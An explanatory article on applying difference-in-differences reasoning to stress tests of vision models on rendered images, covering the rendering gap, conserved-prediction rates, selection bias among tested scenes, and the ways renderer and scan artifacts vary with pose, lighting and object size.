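# Difference-in-differences designs for stress tests on rendered images

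## What a rendered stress test measures and what subtraction removes

In a rendered stress test, a tester evaluates a trained vision model on computer-generated images. The tester changes one factor, such as an object's pose, the lighting or the background, from one value (a level) to another while holding the rest of the scene fixed, and records how often the model still names the object correctly. Difference-in-differences, a method from economics, compares two changes so that anything affecting both equally cancels out. It is relevant here because models often score lower on renders than on photographs, and an auditor who wants to learn about photographs has to remove that penalty. Subtracting one rendered score from another removes the penalty if it is the same at both levels, but researchers disagree about how often that is true.

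A renderer is a program that computes an image from a numerical description of a scene. The description contains a 3D model of the object (usually a mesh, a surface made of small polygons), the materials that determine how the surface reflects light, the light sources, and the camera's position and viewing direction. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (Esfahani, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 families of scenes, generated with the renderer Mitsuba 3 by varying the room, object geometry, pose, material, illumination and camera. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes a testing framework built on another renderer, Blender. The user supplies meshes, environments and a list of changes to try, such as rotation, zoom or a new background.

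The tester can change one entry in the description and leave the others alone. Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, did this with 92 object models in a simulated kitchen under 27 lighting environments. But changing one entry can change more than one visual property. When they moved the camera in a circle around an object, the light on the visible side changed along with the viewpoint, so they ran a second test that kept the camera still and turned the object.

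Photographs rarely offer this control. In a photographic dataset, an object's category tends to go together with its background, lighting and usual camera angle. A model can therefore learn to rely on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, such as the pasture behind a cow. This is a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. A test set of ordinary photographs contains the same pastures as the training set, so a high score on it does not show whether the model recognizes the cow, but an auditor with a renderer can test this by moving the cow to a beach.

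Rendered stress tests now cover many objects and kinds of model. *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) combines 2,618 meshes from 560 classes of ImageNet, the standard photographic dataset for object recognition, with nine adjustable properties of camera, light and background. *SynDORBench* (2026) tests large vision-language models on rendered changes in distance, lighting and viewpoint.

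### Why low accuracy on renders is ambiguous

If a model scores poorly on rendered images of cows on beaches, it may be relying on pasture to recognize cows. It may also handle renders badly whatever the background, because of rendering artifacts such as hide that looks like plastic or shadows that are too hard. Rendering artifacts are visible differences from a photograph caused by the renderer or the 3D model.

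Ruiz and colleagues tested two families of networks, ConvNeXt (convolutional) and Swin (a transformer). The small versions score almost the same on ImageNet photographs (83.1% and 83.2%), but on the full set of renders ConvNeXt scores 27.7% and Swin 22.1%. Swin may be more fragile when objects shrink, turn or disappear behind other objects, or it may transfer less well to the look of the simulated kitchen. Because raw scores don't distinguish these explanations, Ruiz and colleagues consider raw rendered accuracies unfit for comparing the robustness of two models.

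Bad 3D models are another possibility, which Galella and colleagues tried to exclude. For each mesh, they searched camera, light and background settings for at least one image that a standard network would classify correctly. With the best of three networks, they found such an image for 99.5% of the meshes. This check removes unrecognizable meshes, but a mesh that passes from one angle can still look wrong from another.

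There is also direct evidence that models pick up cues from the rendering process. Esfahani and colleagues trained vision-language models to find physical errors in rendered scenes, such as a missing shadow. One model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, had a macro-F1 score (which weights every error type equally) of 64.0% for naming the type of error in new scenes made the same way as its training scenes. When the researchers produced the same errors with a different technique, the score fell to 40.8%. These models were trained on renders, whereas most audits test models trained on photographs, so the result shows that the risk exists but not how large it is in an ordinary audit.

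### The rendering gap

The rendering gap is accuracy on photographs minus accuracy on matching renders at the same factor level. The small ConvNeXt's fall from about 83% to 28% is not a rendering gap, because tiny and half-hidden objects make up a different share of the rendered set than of ImageNet. Without matching, the difference can even be negative. In tests by Leclerc and colleagues, ResNet-18, a common network, recognized 96.8% of rendered bananas but 82.0% of ImageNet's photographs of bananas. For bowls, the figures were 17.5% and 84.0%. These comparisons were unmatched because the renders showed one 3D model per class in an easy pose on a white background, while the photographs showed many different objects in ordinary surroundings.

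Write P(f) for accuracy on photographs at factor level f, and R(f) for accuracy on matching renders. The rendering gap is then

g(f) = P(f) − R(f).

Let f₀ be the reference condition, usually an easy level such as a familiar pose, and f₁ the level under test. The within-render contrast is the fall in accuracy between them, with both scores coming from renders. Since R(f) = P(f) − g(f),

R(f₀) − R(f₁) = [P(f₀) − g(f₀)] − [P(f₁) − g(f₁)]

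= [P(f₀) − P(f₁)] + [g(f₁) − g(f₀)].

The rendered drop equals the real drop, plus the gap at the tested level, minus the gap at the reference condition. This is algebra and needs no assumption. But an auditor who treats the rendered drop as the real drop needs the constant-gap assumption, g(f₁) = g(f₀). If it fails, the bias of the within-render contrast is exactly the gap change, g(f₁) − g(f₀).

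Suppose a model's accuracy on renders falls from 60% at a usual pose to 45% at an unusual one. If accuracy on photographs is 20 points higher at both poses, it falls from 80% to 65%, and the stress test measures the 15-point drop correctly. If the gap between photographs and renders grows to 28 points at the unusual pose, accuracy on photographs falls only 7 points, from 80% to 73%, and the stress test overstates the drop by 8 points. The gap may also shrink, in which case the stress test understates the drop.

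| Gap at usual and unusual pose | Accuracy on renders | Accuracy on photographs | Real drop | Error of the rendered drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 points | 60% → 45% | 80% → 65% | 15 points | none |
| 20 and 28 points | 60% → 45% | 80% → 73% | 7 points | 8 points too high |
| 20 and 12 points | 60% → 45% | 80% → 57% | 23 points | 8 points too low |

The renders give the same two numbers in every row, so no amount of extra rendering at these poses would tell the auditor which row applies. Nor is the size of the gap itself the problem. A constant gap of 20 points does no harm to the comparison, while a gap that moves from 2 points to 10 distorts it by 8. (All of this counts the gap in percentage points; a gap that is constant in points is generally not constant as a ratio or in log-odds.)

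### Difference-in-differences and parallel trends

The best-known example of the economic method is a study of fast-food employment. On April 1, 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while the minimum in neighboring Pennsylvania did not change. Card and Krueger (1994), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania shortly before the increase and again about eight months after it. Average employment per restaurant, in full-time equivalents, rose from 20.4 to 21.0 in New Jersey and fell from 23.3 to 21.2 in Pennsylvania.

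New Jersey's gain of 0.6 workers per restaurant combines the effect of the law with everything else that changed between the two surveys, including the season and the state of the recession. Pennsylvania, where the law didn't apply, lost 2.1 over much the same months. If New Jersey would also have lost 2.1 without the law, its restaurants would have ended the year at 18.3 workers instead of 21.0. The difference, about 2.7 workers per restaurant (2.76 before rounding), is the difference-in-differences estimate. Standard theory predicted job losses, but Card and Krueger found no sign of them.

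The step from 20.4 to 18.3 relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the law, average employment in the two states would have changed by the same amount. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, point out that the two groups may differ from the start. New Jersey's restaurants were smaller, but this does not affect the estimate as long as the resulting bias is the same in both periods.

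Nobody can observe New Jersey in late 1992 without its new minimum wage, so researchers can only look for indirect evidence of what would have happened. Card and Krueger found some in New Jersey restaurants that already paid $5.00 or more and so had little reason to react to the law. These restaurants lost 2.16 workers on average, close to the 2.28 lost by Pennsylvania's restaurants. Critics later disputed the data, though both sides kept the comparison between the two states. *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, a re-evaluation with payroll records from 230 restaurants, found that employment changes varied three times as much in the telephone survey as in the payrolls. In *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase*, Card and Krueger (1998) answered that a combined payroll sample showed no difference in the growth of hours between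 the states after they adjusted for how often firms reported.

A within-render contrast is a single difference, so it makes only the first of the two subtractions in difference-in-differences. It is comparable to New Jersey's gain of 0.6 before Pennsylvania's change is subtracted. Roth and colleagues give a simple model in which the outcome without treatment is the sum of a term for the unit (a restaurant, say), a term for the period, and noise. Subtracting a unit's first score from its second removes the unit term, but removing the period term also requires subtracting the comparison group's change. A constant rendering gap behaves like the unit term and disappears in the first subtraction, while a gap that changes with pose or lighting behaves like the period term and remains in the result.

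A full difference-in-differences design needs a second difference, which may be across models, observers, objects or domains (photographs against renders). The constant-gap assumption is a parallel-trends assumption about photographs and renders, since it requires accuracy to fall by the same amount on both. Unlike economists, who can't observe the missing counterfactual, auditors can take the missing photographs, for example by turning a real chair upside down, although doing so is expensive.

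### From a drop in accuracy to a shortcut

An auditor who finds a 15-point drop on renders of upside-down chairs knows, within sampling error, that accuracy falls on renders. Whether it would also fall on photographs depends on the gap change. Even a perfect set of photographs of upside-down chairs would not show whether a shortcut causes the drop.

Leclerc and colleagues rebuilt rendered scenes in a real room to test whether the results held for photographs. For each object, they chose five renders that ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified, then photographed the same arrangements. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both, which makes it unlikely that most of the failures were artifacts of rendering. But this figure pools poses and positions, so we can't tell from it whether the gap is larger at an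 unusual pose than at a usual one.

The simplest alternative to a shortcut as an explanation for failure is missing coverage, where the training data contained few or no examples at the tested level and the model never learned what the object looks like there. Galella and colleagues found that camera distance and elevation were among the strongest influences on recognition across 20 networks, and they attribute the failures to distances and elevations that are "presumably underrepresented" in ImageNet. A model that has never seen a chair from below can fail to recognize one even when the picture contains no misleading feature.

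In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) planted a shortcut and a coverage failure in one model to see whether an audit could tell them apart. The model classified simple shapes. In the training images, a shape's horizontal position always gave away its class (the shortcut), and the shapes appeared in only a few of 40 possible orientations (the coverage failure). Sarkar then measured how strongly the model's errors depended on each factor, using the F statistic (variation between levels relative to variation within them). Orientation scored 45.9, horizontal position only 2.1, and shape size, where Sarkar had planted nothing, 5.8.

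A ranking by sensitivity would therefore have put the real shortcut below a factor with no planted fault. Sarkar identified the orientation problem by checking whether performance dropped on levels missing from the training set, which an auditor can do only with some knowledge of the training data. Training and test images came from the same generator, so a rendering gap could not have confounded the results.

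A more direct test changes the suspected shortcut itself. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that accuracy on a rendered mug fell when the inside of the mug was visible, and that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee. They filled the rendered mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee while keeping the viewpoint fixed. ResNet-18 predicted the same class for all the liquids in only 20.7% of viewpoints, and it was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. This is better evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy at an odd pose, because only the contents changed. But it comes entirely from renders, and the network recognized the rendered mug only 13.4% of the time even in an easy pose on a white background, against 42.0% for ImageNet's photographs of mugs.

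## The view that comparing within renders is enough

A comparison between two renders of a chair can still be valid when accuracy on rendered chairs is low. Researchers who compare only renders with each other rely on this point and on the tester's control over the scene. The tester can change only the angle and keep the mesh, materials, renderer and correct label the same. The chair then serves as its own control, like a patient in a drug trial that measures blood pressure before and after treatment.

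Only a gap change can then mislead the tester, so a critic has to name an artifact that hurts recognition more at one level than at the other. Pointing out that renders look artificial is not enough. Ranking two models requires even less, because the gap can change as long as it changes by the same amount in both models. Both drops are then biased equally, and the difference between them stays the same.

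Several test sets follow this logic. Virtual KITTI changes the weather or lighting in rendered driving videos and keeps everything else the same. ImageNet-9, built from photographs, pairs changed backgrounds with a matched control. *PUG* (2023) includes 88,328 images of 724 rendered objects from 151 ImageNet classes, with a single factor changed at a time. Ruiz and colleagues develop the argument most fully and call their method Counterfactual Simulation Testing.

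### Why raw accuracy on renders cannot rank two models

Ruiz and colleagues compared ConvNeXt and Swin, both recent designs in 2022, in five pairs matched closely in size and ImageNet accuracy. The largest pair, which was also trained on the bigger ImageNet-22k collection, shows the same pattern as the small pair. ConvNeXt scored 86.6% and Swin 86.3% on ImageNet photographs, but they scored 43.1% and 36.3% on the full rendered set. If this 6.8-point gap is the same on all renders, including the easiest, the two networks are equally robust to changes in the scene.

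Penalties do differ this much between models. *PoseBench* (2026) compares families of vision models on rendered templates and on real images, using a ranking score with a maximum of 1. Here the models scored higher on the renders, by amounts ranging from 0.195 for DINOv2 to 0.355 for DeiT III. DeiT III beat an ordinary supervised vision transformer on templates (0.879 to 0.841) but lost to it on real images (0.524 to 0.571), so the rendered scores alone would have put the two in the wrong order.

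### The conserved-prediction rate

To get around the problem, Ruiz and colleagues first record what a network gets right in an easy reference condition, and then compute the share of those correct answers that survive a change in the scene. They call this share the proportion of correct conserved predictions, or PCCP. With their average over objects and lighting written as a single sum, the conserved-prediction rate at factor level θ is

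C(θ) = (1 / n(S)) × Σ 1[ f(x(s, θ)) = f(x(s, θ₀)) ], summed over all scenes s in S.

Here s is a scene (one object under one lighting environment), x(s, θ) is the image of that scene rendered at level θ, and f(x(s, θ)) is the network's prediction for that image. The reference condition is θ₀, and S is the set of n(S) scenes that the network classifies correctly at θ₀. The bracket with the 1 in front equals 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if they differ. Since the network starts out correct on every scene in S, agreement means that it is still correct.

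Suppose a tester renders 100 scenes with the camera at 45° and again from directly above. Model A gets 80 right at 45°. From above, it gets 60 of those 80 right, plus 4 of the other 20, so its conserved-prediction rate is 60/80, or 75%, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 64%. Model B gets 50 right at 45°. From above, it gets 40 of those 50 right, plus 2 of the other 50, so its conserved-prediction rate is 40/50, or 80%, and its accuracy falls from 50% to 42%. Model B therefore has the higher conserved-prediction rate, even though Model A is more accurate from above.

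The 4 scenes that A gained and the 2 that B gained do not enter the rate at all. As a result, it can fall below 100% even when the factor makes no difference on average. If a network gets 80 scenes right at both levels, but loses 8 and gains 8 along the way, its rate is 72/80, or 90%, although its accuracy has not moved. A within-render contrast in percentage points would be zero. (Dividing by the starting count also amounts to treating the rendering penalty as constant in ratio terms.)

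### What the 2022 experiments found

The rendered set, the Naturalistic Variation Object Dataset, contains 272,000 images. Ruiz and colleagues chose objects that networks classify easily, and removed two classes, iPod and paintbrush, because every architecture did very badly on them. They also dropped seven of the remaining 99 object models for low quality or inconsistent size. The final 92 are spread unevenly across the classes, with 15 pillows and 10 computer mice but only one microwave and one cowboy hat.

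For their main results, Ruiz and colleagues used top-5 scoring, which credits a network if the right label is among its five highest-ranked guesses. They considered top-1 results too noisy to interpret because the objects stand on a dining table, and "dining table" is itself an ImageNet label. A network could recognize a hammer and still rank the table first.

The elevation test uses a camera at 45° as its reference condition, the scale test uses the object at full size, and the occlusion test uses the same scene without the occluder. The occluder is a stone bookend, a red die or a green L-shaped block.

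| Factor | Range | ConvNeXt against Swin, by conserved-prediction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Camera elevation | 0° to 90° in steps of 5° | ConvNeXt ahead in views from above |
| Camera moving around the object | full circle in steps of 30° | ConvNeXt ahead almost throughout |
| Object turning on the spot | full circle in steps of 15° | ConvNeXt ahead on average, by a smaller margin |
| Object scale | 20% to 100% of full size | ConvNeXt far ahead in three of five pairs, about equal in two |
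| Occlusion | occluder crosses from left to right | about equal, Swin ahead when the object is most hidden |

All the networks lost a large share of their correct answers. The largest ConvNeXt did best with the camera looking straight down, still recognizing about 73% of the objects it had recognized at 45°. Networks that were larger or had more training data generally did better on every factor. ConvNeXt's margin was smaller when the object turned under fixed lighting than when the camera circled it, and Ruiz and colleagues infer that ConvNeXt copes better with changes in lighting too.

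Some networks did not follow the pattern of their family. ConvNeXt networks usually led on elevation, but the small ConvNeXt did very badly at low elevations. For the smallest objects, the Tiny and Base versions of Swin were slightly ahead.

Ruiz and colleagues also trained all the networks for 30 more epochs on the simulated objects, in the reference pose and under bright light, and then repeated the rotation test. ConvNeXt was again ahead, although the performance of some of its small versions collapsed when the object was turned by 180°. This result makes it less likely that unfamiliarity with the simulator explains the ranking. It is weak evidence for a constant gap, though, because the extra training used only one pose, and a network trained on the front of a simulated microwave may be no more familiar with the back than before.

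Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to generalize from simulated images to the real world. They answer that the renders are realistic, that the networks do very well on them under ideal conditions, and that the conserved-prediction rate abstracts further from the domain gap. They also warn that it is hard to generalize about convolutional networks and transformers because the architectures keep changing. The comparison of ConvNeXt with Swin is now mainly of historical interest, but testers can apply the method to any classifier.

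### Each model has its own selected set

The conserved-prediction rate excludes every scene that a network fails to recognize in the reference condition. This is appropriate if a bad mesh caused the failure, since the scene provides no information about robustness. But some of the excluded objects are simply hard to recognize, and a network that fails on them in the reference condition is never tested on them from above. Each network is then evaluated on a different set of scenes, and the weaker network's set is likely to be easier.

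In the example with models A and B, assume that the 50 scenes B recognizes at 45° are all among A's 80. The other 30 are harder scenes that only A recognizes.

| Scenes correct at 45° | Model A still correct from above | Model B still correct from above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 that both recognize | 45 (90%) | 40 (80%) |
| 30 that only A recognizes | 15 (50%) | does not count |
| All that the model recognizes | 60 of 80 (75%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

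Model A does better than B on the shared scenes and also recognizes 30 that B misses, but those 30 scenes bring its overall rate below B's. Conditioning on success removes the difference in starting accuracy, but it also means the two models are scored on sets of scenes that differ in difficulty.

How much this matters depends on how far the selected sets differ. At full size, the largest ConvNeXt and Swin had top-5 accuracies of 93.8% and 90.5%. Even if they had failed on entirely different scenes, both would have recognized at least 84.3% of the total, or about nine-tenths of ConvNeXt's selected set. The rest of that set could therefore have moved ConvNeXt's rate by at most about 10 points, and only if it kept every shared scene and lost every other one. A realistic figure is much smaller. The smaller networks recognized fewer renders overall, so the limit on this effect may be looser for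 them.

ConvNeXt generalized better to the simulator in every pair, so its selected sets probably contained more of the hard objects. This bias would put ConvNeXt at a disadvantage, but it still led on pose and in most of the scale tests, so the objection doesn't seem to undermine those results. The same reasoning applies to the finding that larger networks are more robust.

Swin's small lead under heavy occlusion is less secure, because Swin probably had the easier set. As one of two pieces of evidence for the lead, Ruiz and colleagues report that Swin held up better than ConvNeXt when they deleted random patches from ImageNet photographs, especially once more than half of the image was gone. This test uses no renders, but they consider deleted patches an imperfect substitute for a real object blocking the view.

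They also counted all conserved predictions, including wrong ones, which avoids the selection because it keeps every scene. Swin's advantage was even larger on this measure, but a network that answered "dining table" to everything would score 100% on it. In their supplement, they also write that Swin V2, a later version with a nearly identical response to occluders, is less robust to occlusion than ConvNeXt, which is hard to reconcile with the main result.

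A tester can avoid unequal sets by using one set for all models, such as the scenes that every model recognizes in the reference condition. Galella and colleagues instead validated their meshes with three reference networks, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and tested all 20 networks on the meshes that passed. The three reference networks were also among the 20, but nearly every mesh passed, so the filter could hardly favor any network.

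Stricter filters leave more room for bias. The test set in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) excludes objects that a classifier identified correctly in fewer than 10% of renders and objects for which no predicted class clearly dominated. It contains 14,789 objects from a collection of 46,207. Sharing this set makes the comparison fair, but the result concerns objects that were already fairly easy for some classifier.

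### Graded shifts on generated images

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to images from a diffusion model, a program that learns from captioned pictures to produce new ones from text. The paper defines robustness as the relative drop in accuracy on altered images and reports it for more than 40 classifiers. The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts: eight styles, such as cartoon or tattoo, and six weather or air conditions, such as heavy snow or fog.

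For each class and shift, Dünkel and colleagues trained a small add-on to the diffusion model that pushes an image toward, say, a dog in heavy snow. A multiplier from 0 to 2.5 sets the strength. They kept the random seed the same and switched the add-on off during the first quarter of generation, so the composition changes little as the snow increases. This yields 32,028 images at each of six strengths.

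Their summary score is the relative corruption error. For one shift and a classifier f, with E(s) for the error rate at strength s, it is

Σ [E_f(s) − E_f(0)] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s) − E_AlexNet(0)], summed over the strengths s.

The numerator is a within-render contrast. It subtracts the classifier's error on unshifted generated images from its error on shifted ones, then sums the differences over the shift strengths. The denominator is the same sum for AlexNet, an old network used as a common reference, so a score of 0.6 means the classifier's error rose 60% as much as AlexNet's.

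Subtracting the starting error can change a ranking. The base version of ConvNeXt was right on 93% of unshifted images and 79% of the most strongly shifted ones. DeiT3, a transformer of similar size, went from 91% to 79%. ConvNeXt had the lower overall error, but DeiT3 had the better relative score, 0.610 against 0.686, because its accuracy started lower and fell by less. Among networks of this size with the same training data, a state-space model called VMamba had the best relative score, 0.574. Rankings also changed with the strength of the shift. For the painting style, a standard vision transformer led at low strength but fell behind at high strength, which a test at a single strength would have missed.

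Diffusion models give testers less control than 3D renderers do. With a renderer, the tester adds snow by editing the scene description, while a diffusion model adds whatever tends to accompany the word "snow" in its training data. Dünkel and colleagues concede that failures cannot always be attributed to the intended shift alone, and that the difference between real and synthetic images can bias the results.

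Dünkel and colleagues also had to filter out pictures in which the object was no longer recognizable, which brings back a selection effect in another form. Their filter uses two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and discards images that these models place too far from the class or from the unshifted picture. They avoided ImageNet-trained models in the filter so as not to favor the classifiers under test. But those classifiers include versions of CLIP and DINOv2, which have some of the best relative scores (0.228 for a large CLIP model and 0.349 for a large DINOv2 model). These versions may well be more robust, but the filter may also have removed many of the images on which they would have failed.

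In one comparison with photographs, Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs from OOD-CV, a dataset that labels individual weather conditions, and tested it on both OOD-CV's bad-weather photographs and their own generated weather. Its accuracy on the generated images stayed near 95% up to strength 1.5 and then declined, but remained above its accuracy on the photographs. They suspect that the photographs are harder for other reasons, such as image quality and size. Generated fog may also be easier to see through than real fog, in which case the benchmark understates the real drop. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because the two sets of images are not matched in strength or content.

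### Audits of current models

Comparisons within renders remain common in 2025 and 2026, now often with vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and with models that control robots. *ENACT* (2025) reports how InternVL3.5's results change from a rendered baseline and tests whether the changes are statistically significant. It also tests whether rendering quality affects GPT-5 mini's results.

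The recent measure most similar to the conserved-prediction rate comes from *4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026). A model must match a rendered landscape to the same place among four candidates. The appearance changes in every trial, and the camera either stays in the same position or rotates. Frey treats accuracy without rotation as the denominator for any claim about viewpoint. With rotation, accuracy fell from 100% to 31% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 65% to 39% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 100% to 82% for a human observer.

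GPT-5.6 Luna scored 31% on rotated trials, where guessing gives 25%, so it kept very little of its ability once the camera moved. It had no trouble reading the unrotated renders. Frey then increased the median layout distance between the wrong answers and the right one from 6.8 to 31.4 meters, while keeping the target and the viewpoints the same. Accuracy on rotated trials rose from 39% to 85% for Gemini and from 31% to 55% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A general inability to interpret rotated renders would not disappear when only the wrong answers change, so this result supports Frey's reading that the models have a coarse sense of layout.

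A small drop in accuracy can also mislead when a model's scores are already low. In this design, Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell only one point, from 30% without rotation to 29% with it, because it was close to guessing throughout. Similarly, in *PoseBench*, DeiT III hardly declines as objects become more hidden, but only because its scores are low from the start. A baseline can also be imprecise if it has few trials. Frey's unrotated condition has just 20, so Gemini's 65% is 13 correct answers, with a 95% interval from about 43% to 82%.

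In robotics, testers often train and test a model in the same simulator. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports a robot policy that succeeded in 91.1% of simulated tasks with the standard camera and 16.8% with altered cameras. The policy had learned from simulated images with the standard camera, so moving from photographs to renders cannot explain the drop. Training on the same scenes rendered from other camera positions raised success with altered cameras to 79.8%, which suggests that the original training images had too little variety in camera position. Measuring the drop in the simulator requires no constant-gap assumption, but using it to forecast a real robot's performance does.

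Breakdowns by factor raise the same issue. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), the OpenVLA-OFT policy succeeded in 56.4% of simulated tasks after changes to the camera, 88.7% after changes to the light and 93.3% after changes to the background. *RoboLab* (2026) reports success rates of 90% to 100% under changes in shadows, color temperature and light intensity, and losses below 5% from new background and table textures. Inferring from these results that cameras matter and lighting doesn't requires the constant-gap assumption, for the small drops as much as for the large ones. If simulated shadows are easier to handle than real ones, a policy can pass every lighting test in the simulator and still fail beside a real sunny window.

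## The view that rendering error changes with the factor tested

A tester who edits one entry in a scene description controls the description, but not the errors a renderer makes when turning it into an image. In their review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) write that varying one factor with the others fixed lets a tester attribute a change in performance directly to that factor, and that conclusions from synthetic tests depend on how faithful the simulation is. The two statements are compatible if the simulation is equally faithful at every factor level. Those who hold that rendering error changes with the factor tested think it usually isn't, because the error depends on the same things an audit varies, such as the camera angle, the brightness of the lights and the size of the object in the image. The performance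 drop measured on rendered images can then be too large or too small, depending on whether the gap between rendered and real images grows or shrinks at the tested level.

### Scanned objects and their hidden sides

Many 3D models come from photogrammetry, in which software reconstructs an object's surface from overlapping photographs. In *Exploring the Sim2Real Gap using Digital Twins*, Sudhakar, Hanzelka and colleagues (2023) worked with professional 3D artists to list the usual defects. Holes appear where the photographs cover too few angles, where one part of the object hides another, or where the surface is shiny, black or featureless. Texture comes out blurred or doubled when the photographs are out of focus or the software misjudges the camera positions.

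The underside is a particular problem because an object has to stand on something during the scan. *Google Scanned Objects* (Downs, Francis and colleagues, 2022) reports that three earlier collections of scans, YCB, BigBIRD and KIT, generally lack object bases. A mug from such a collection can look normal from the side but have no proper bottom. Tipping it over hides a good part of the mesh and shows a bad one, so the gap grows and the audit overstates the drop. The bias would reverse if the reference view showed the defect, but testers tend to choose an ordinary view as the reference, and scanners usually cover those views well.

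Some materials scan badly from every angle. *DIO* (2024), a set of scanned indoor objects, reports that its scanner could not capture reflective, translucent or transparent surfaces, and that scans of such objects were often deformed or incomplete. If a scan puts a false dent in a kettle, the error still matters more in some poses than in others, because the dent isn't always in view.

### Reflections that stay in the texture

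Photogrammetry takes an object's colors from photographs, which also contain the highlights and shadows present during the scan. Leclerc and colleagues note that the method tends to record reflections as part of the object's color and can't model how metallic or reflective a surface is. If a tester moves the lamp to the other side of a real kettle, the highlight moves too, but on a scanned kettle the recorded highlight stays where it was.

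This can bias a lighting test in either direction. An old highlight that conflicts with the new shadows may cause extra network errors and make the rendered drop too large. But a kettle whose appearance is partly fixed also changes too little when the light changes. The models that Downs and colleagues released have diffuse textures, which give surface color without mirror-like reflections, so a rendered steel kettle never produces the glare that can hide a real one's outline, and the rendered drop is too small.

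Leclerc and colleagues rebuilt rendered scenes in a real room and found that the network's successes and failures in the two settings matched less well for metallic objects, such as the hammer and the drill, than for the bowl, the mug and the sandal. They had already adjusted the textures by hand, and suggest that more precise tuning might improve the match. The comparison doesn't show whether the mismatch depended on the lighting.

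### Dark and overexposed scenes

Renderers differ in how they compute light. Rasterization, the usual method in games, projects the polygons of a scene onto the image and colors them with approximate formulas. Path tracing simulates the routes light takes from lamps to the camera, including reflections off walls and furniture. *Detection and Pose Estimation of flat, Texture-less Industry Objects on HoloLens* (2024) and *Photorealistic Image Synthesis for Object Instance Detection* (Hodaň, Vineet and colleagues, 2019) both point to physically incorrect lighting as a weakness of rasterization.

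Rendering error is small when a lamp shines directly on the object. In a corridor lit through an open door, nearly all the light reaching the object has bounced off other surfaces first. A renderer that simulates only direct light makes the object too dark, which inflates the drop in performance measured on rendered images. Adding a uniform glow to compensate can make the object too easy to see, which reduces the measured drop.

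Hodaň and colleagues found some evidence that how much poor rendering hurts detection depends on the scene. They trained object detectors on path-traced images rendered at low and high quality, then tested them on photographs. They scored the detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which has a maximum of 100.

| Rendered scenes | Network | Low quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnished rooms, complex lighting | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 49.8 | 55.9 |
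| Furnished rooms, complex lighting | ResNet-101 | 44.6 | 49.9 |
| Warehouse shelf, simple lighting | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 72.9 | 71.9 |
| Warehouse shelf, simple lighting | ResNet-101 | 65.1 | 68.4 |

With Inception-ResNet-v2, better rendering added 6.1 points in the furnished rooms and nothing on the shelf. Hodaň and colleagues attribute the difference to the shelf's simple light and mostly matte materials, which look fairly clean even at low quality. The difference was smaller with ResNet-101, which gained 5.3 points in the rooms and 3.3 on the shelf. The two sets also contained different objects, so lighting may not fully explain the difference.

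Path tracing adds its own error because it relies on random sampling. As *Ray Tracing using HIP* (2026) explains, light can take infinitely many routes from a lamp to the camera, so the program follows a random sample of them for each pixel and averages the results. Too few samples make the image grainy, and because the standard error of an average falls with the square root of the sample size, halving the grain takes four times as many routes. *Survey: Machine Learning in Production Rendering* (2020) recommends spending more samples on the pixels where light transport is hard. A dim room with a hidden lamp has many such pixels, since most random routes never reach the lamp, so a tester who uses the same number of samples for every scene gets more grain there than in a bright room. A common remedy is to aim some rays straight at the lamps. According to *Photon-Driven Neural Path Guiding*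 (2020), this helps greatly in some scenes and little in others, depending partly on how visible the lights are.

Testers can also run a denoiser, a program that removes the grain. In *Denoising Monte Carlo Renders with Diffusion Models*, Vavilala, Vasanth and Forsyth (2024) show a test image with four samples per pixel where existing denoisers left splotchy or blurred regions and broken lines in the texture. If such damage occurs mostly in dark scenes, the rendered drop from bright to dark is too large.

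Photographs taken in the dark have noise, and often motion blur because the shutter stays open longer. A render with neither may be easier than the photograph it stands for, in which case the performance drop measured on renders is too small. *On Rendering Synthetic Images for Training an Object Detector* (2014) removed motion blur, random noise, blurred object edges and material properties one at a time from its training renders. Each removal made the detectors worse, so these effects can matter, at least during training.

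The last step in rendering is to fit the computed light into an ordinary image file, which holds a much narrower range of brightness. Exposure determines which part of the range stays visible, and a tone-mapping curve compresses the rest. A phone camera adapts these settings to the scene. A tester who keeps them fixed may turn a dim object almost black when a phone would have brightened it, and so overstate the drop in performance. *Augmented Reality Meets Computer Vision* (2017) needed color curves and gamma transformations (which brighten or darken the midtones) to match rendered cars to real street images. A curve chosen for a street at noon may not suit it at dusk.

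### Small objects and missing shadows

As an object shrinks in the image, its details become finer than the pixels. *The Importance of Anti-Aliasing in Tiny Object Detection* (2023) studies objects that often measure less than 20 by 20 pixels, and describes how coarse sampling can make a signal look completely different from the original, a distortion known as aliasing. The paper concerns sampling inside the network, which affects photographs and renders alike. But a renderer also samples the scene at a limited number of points per pixel, so the thin handle of a distant mug may look jagged or broken. In that case, a test that shrinks the object, as Ruiz and colleagues did down to 20% of full size, overstates the drop in performance. If the tester samples each pixel densely but leaves out the blur of a real lens, the small mug may instead be too sharp and the measured drop too small.

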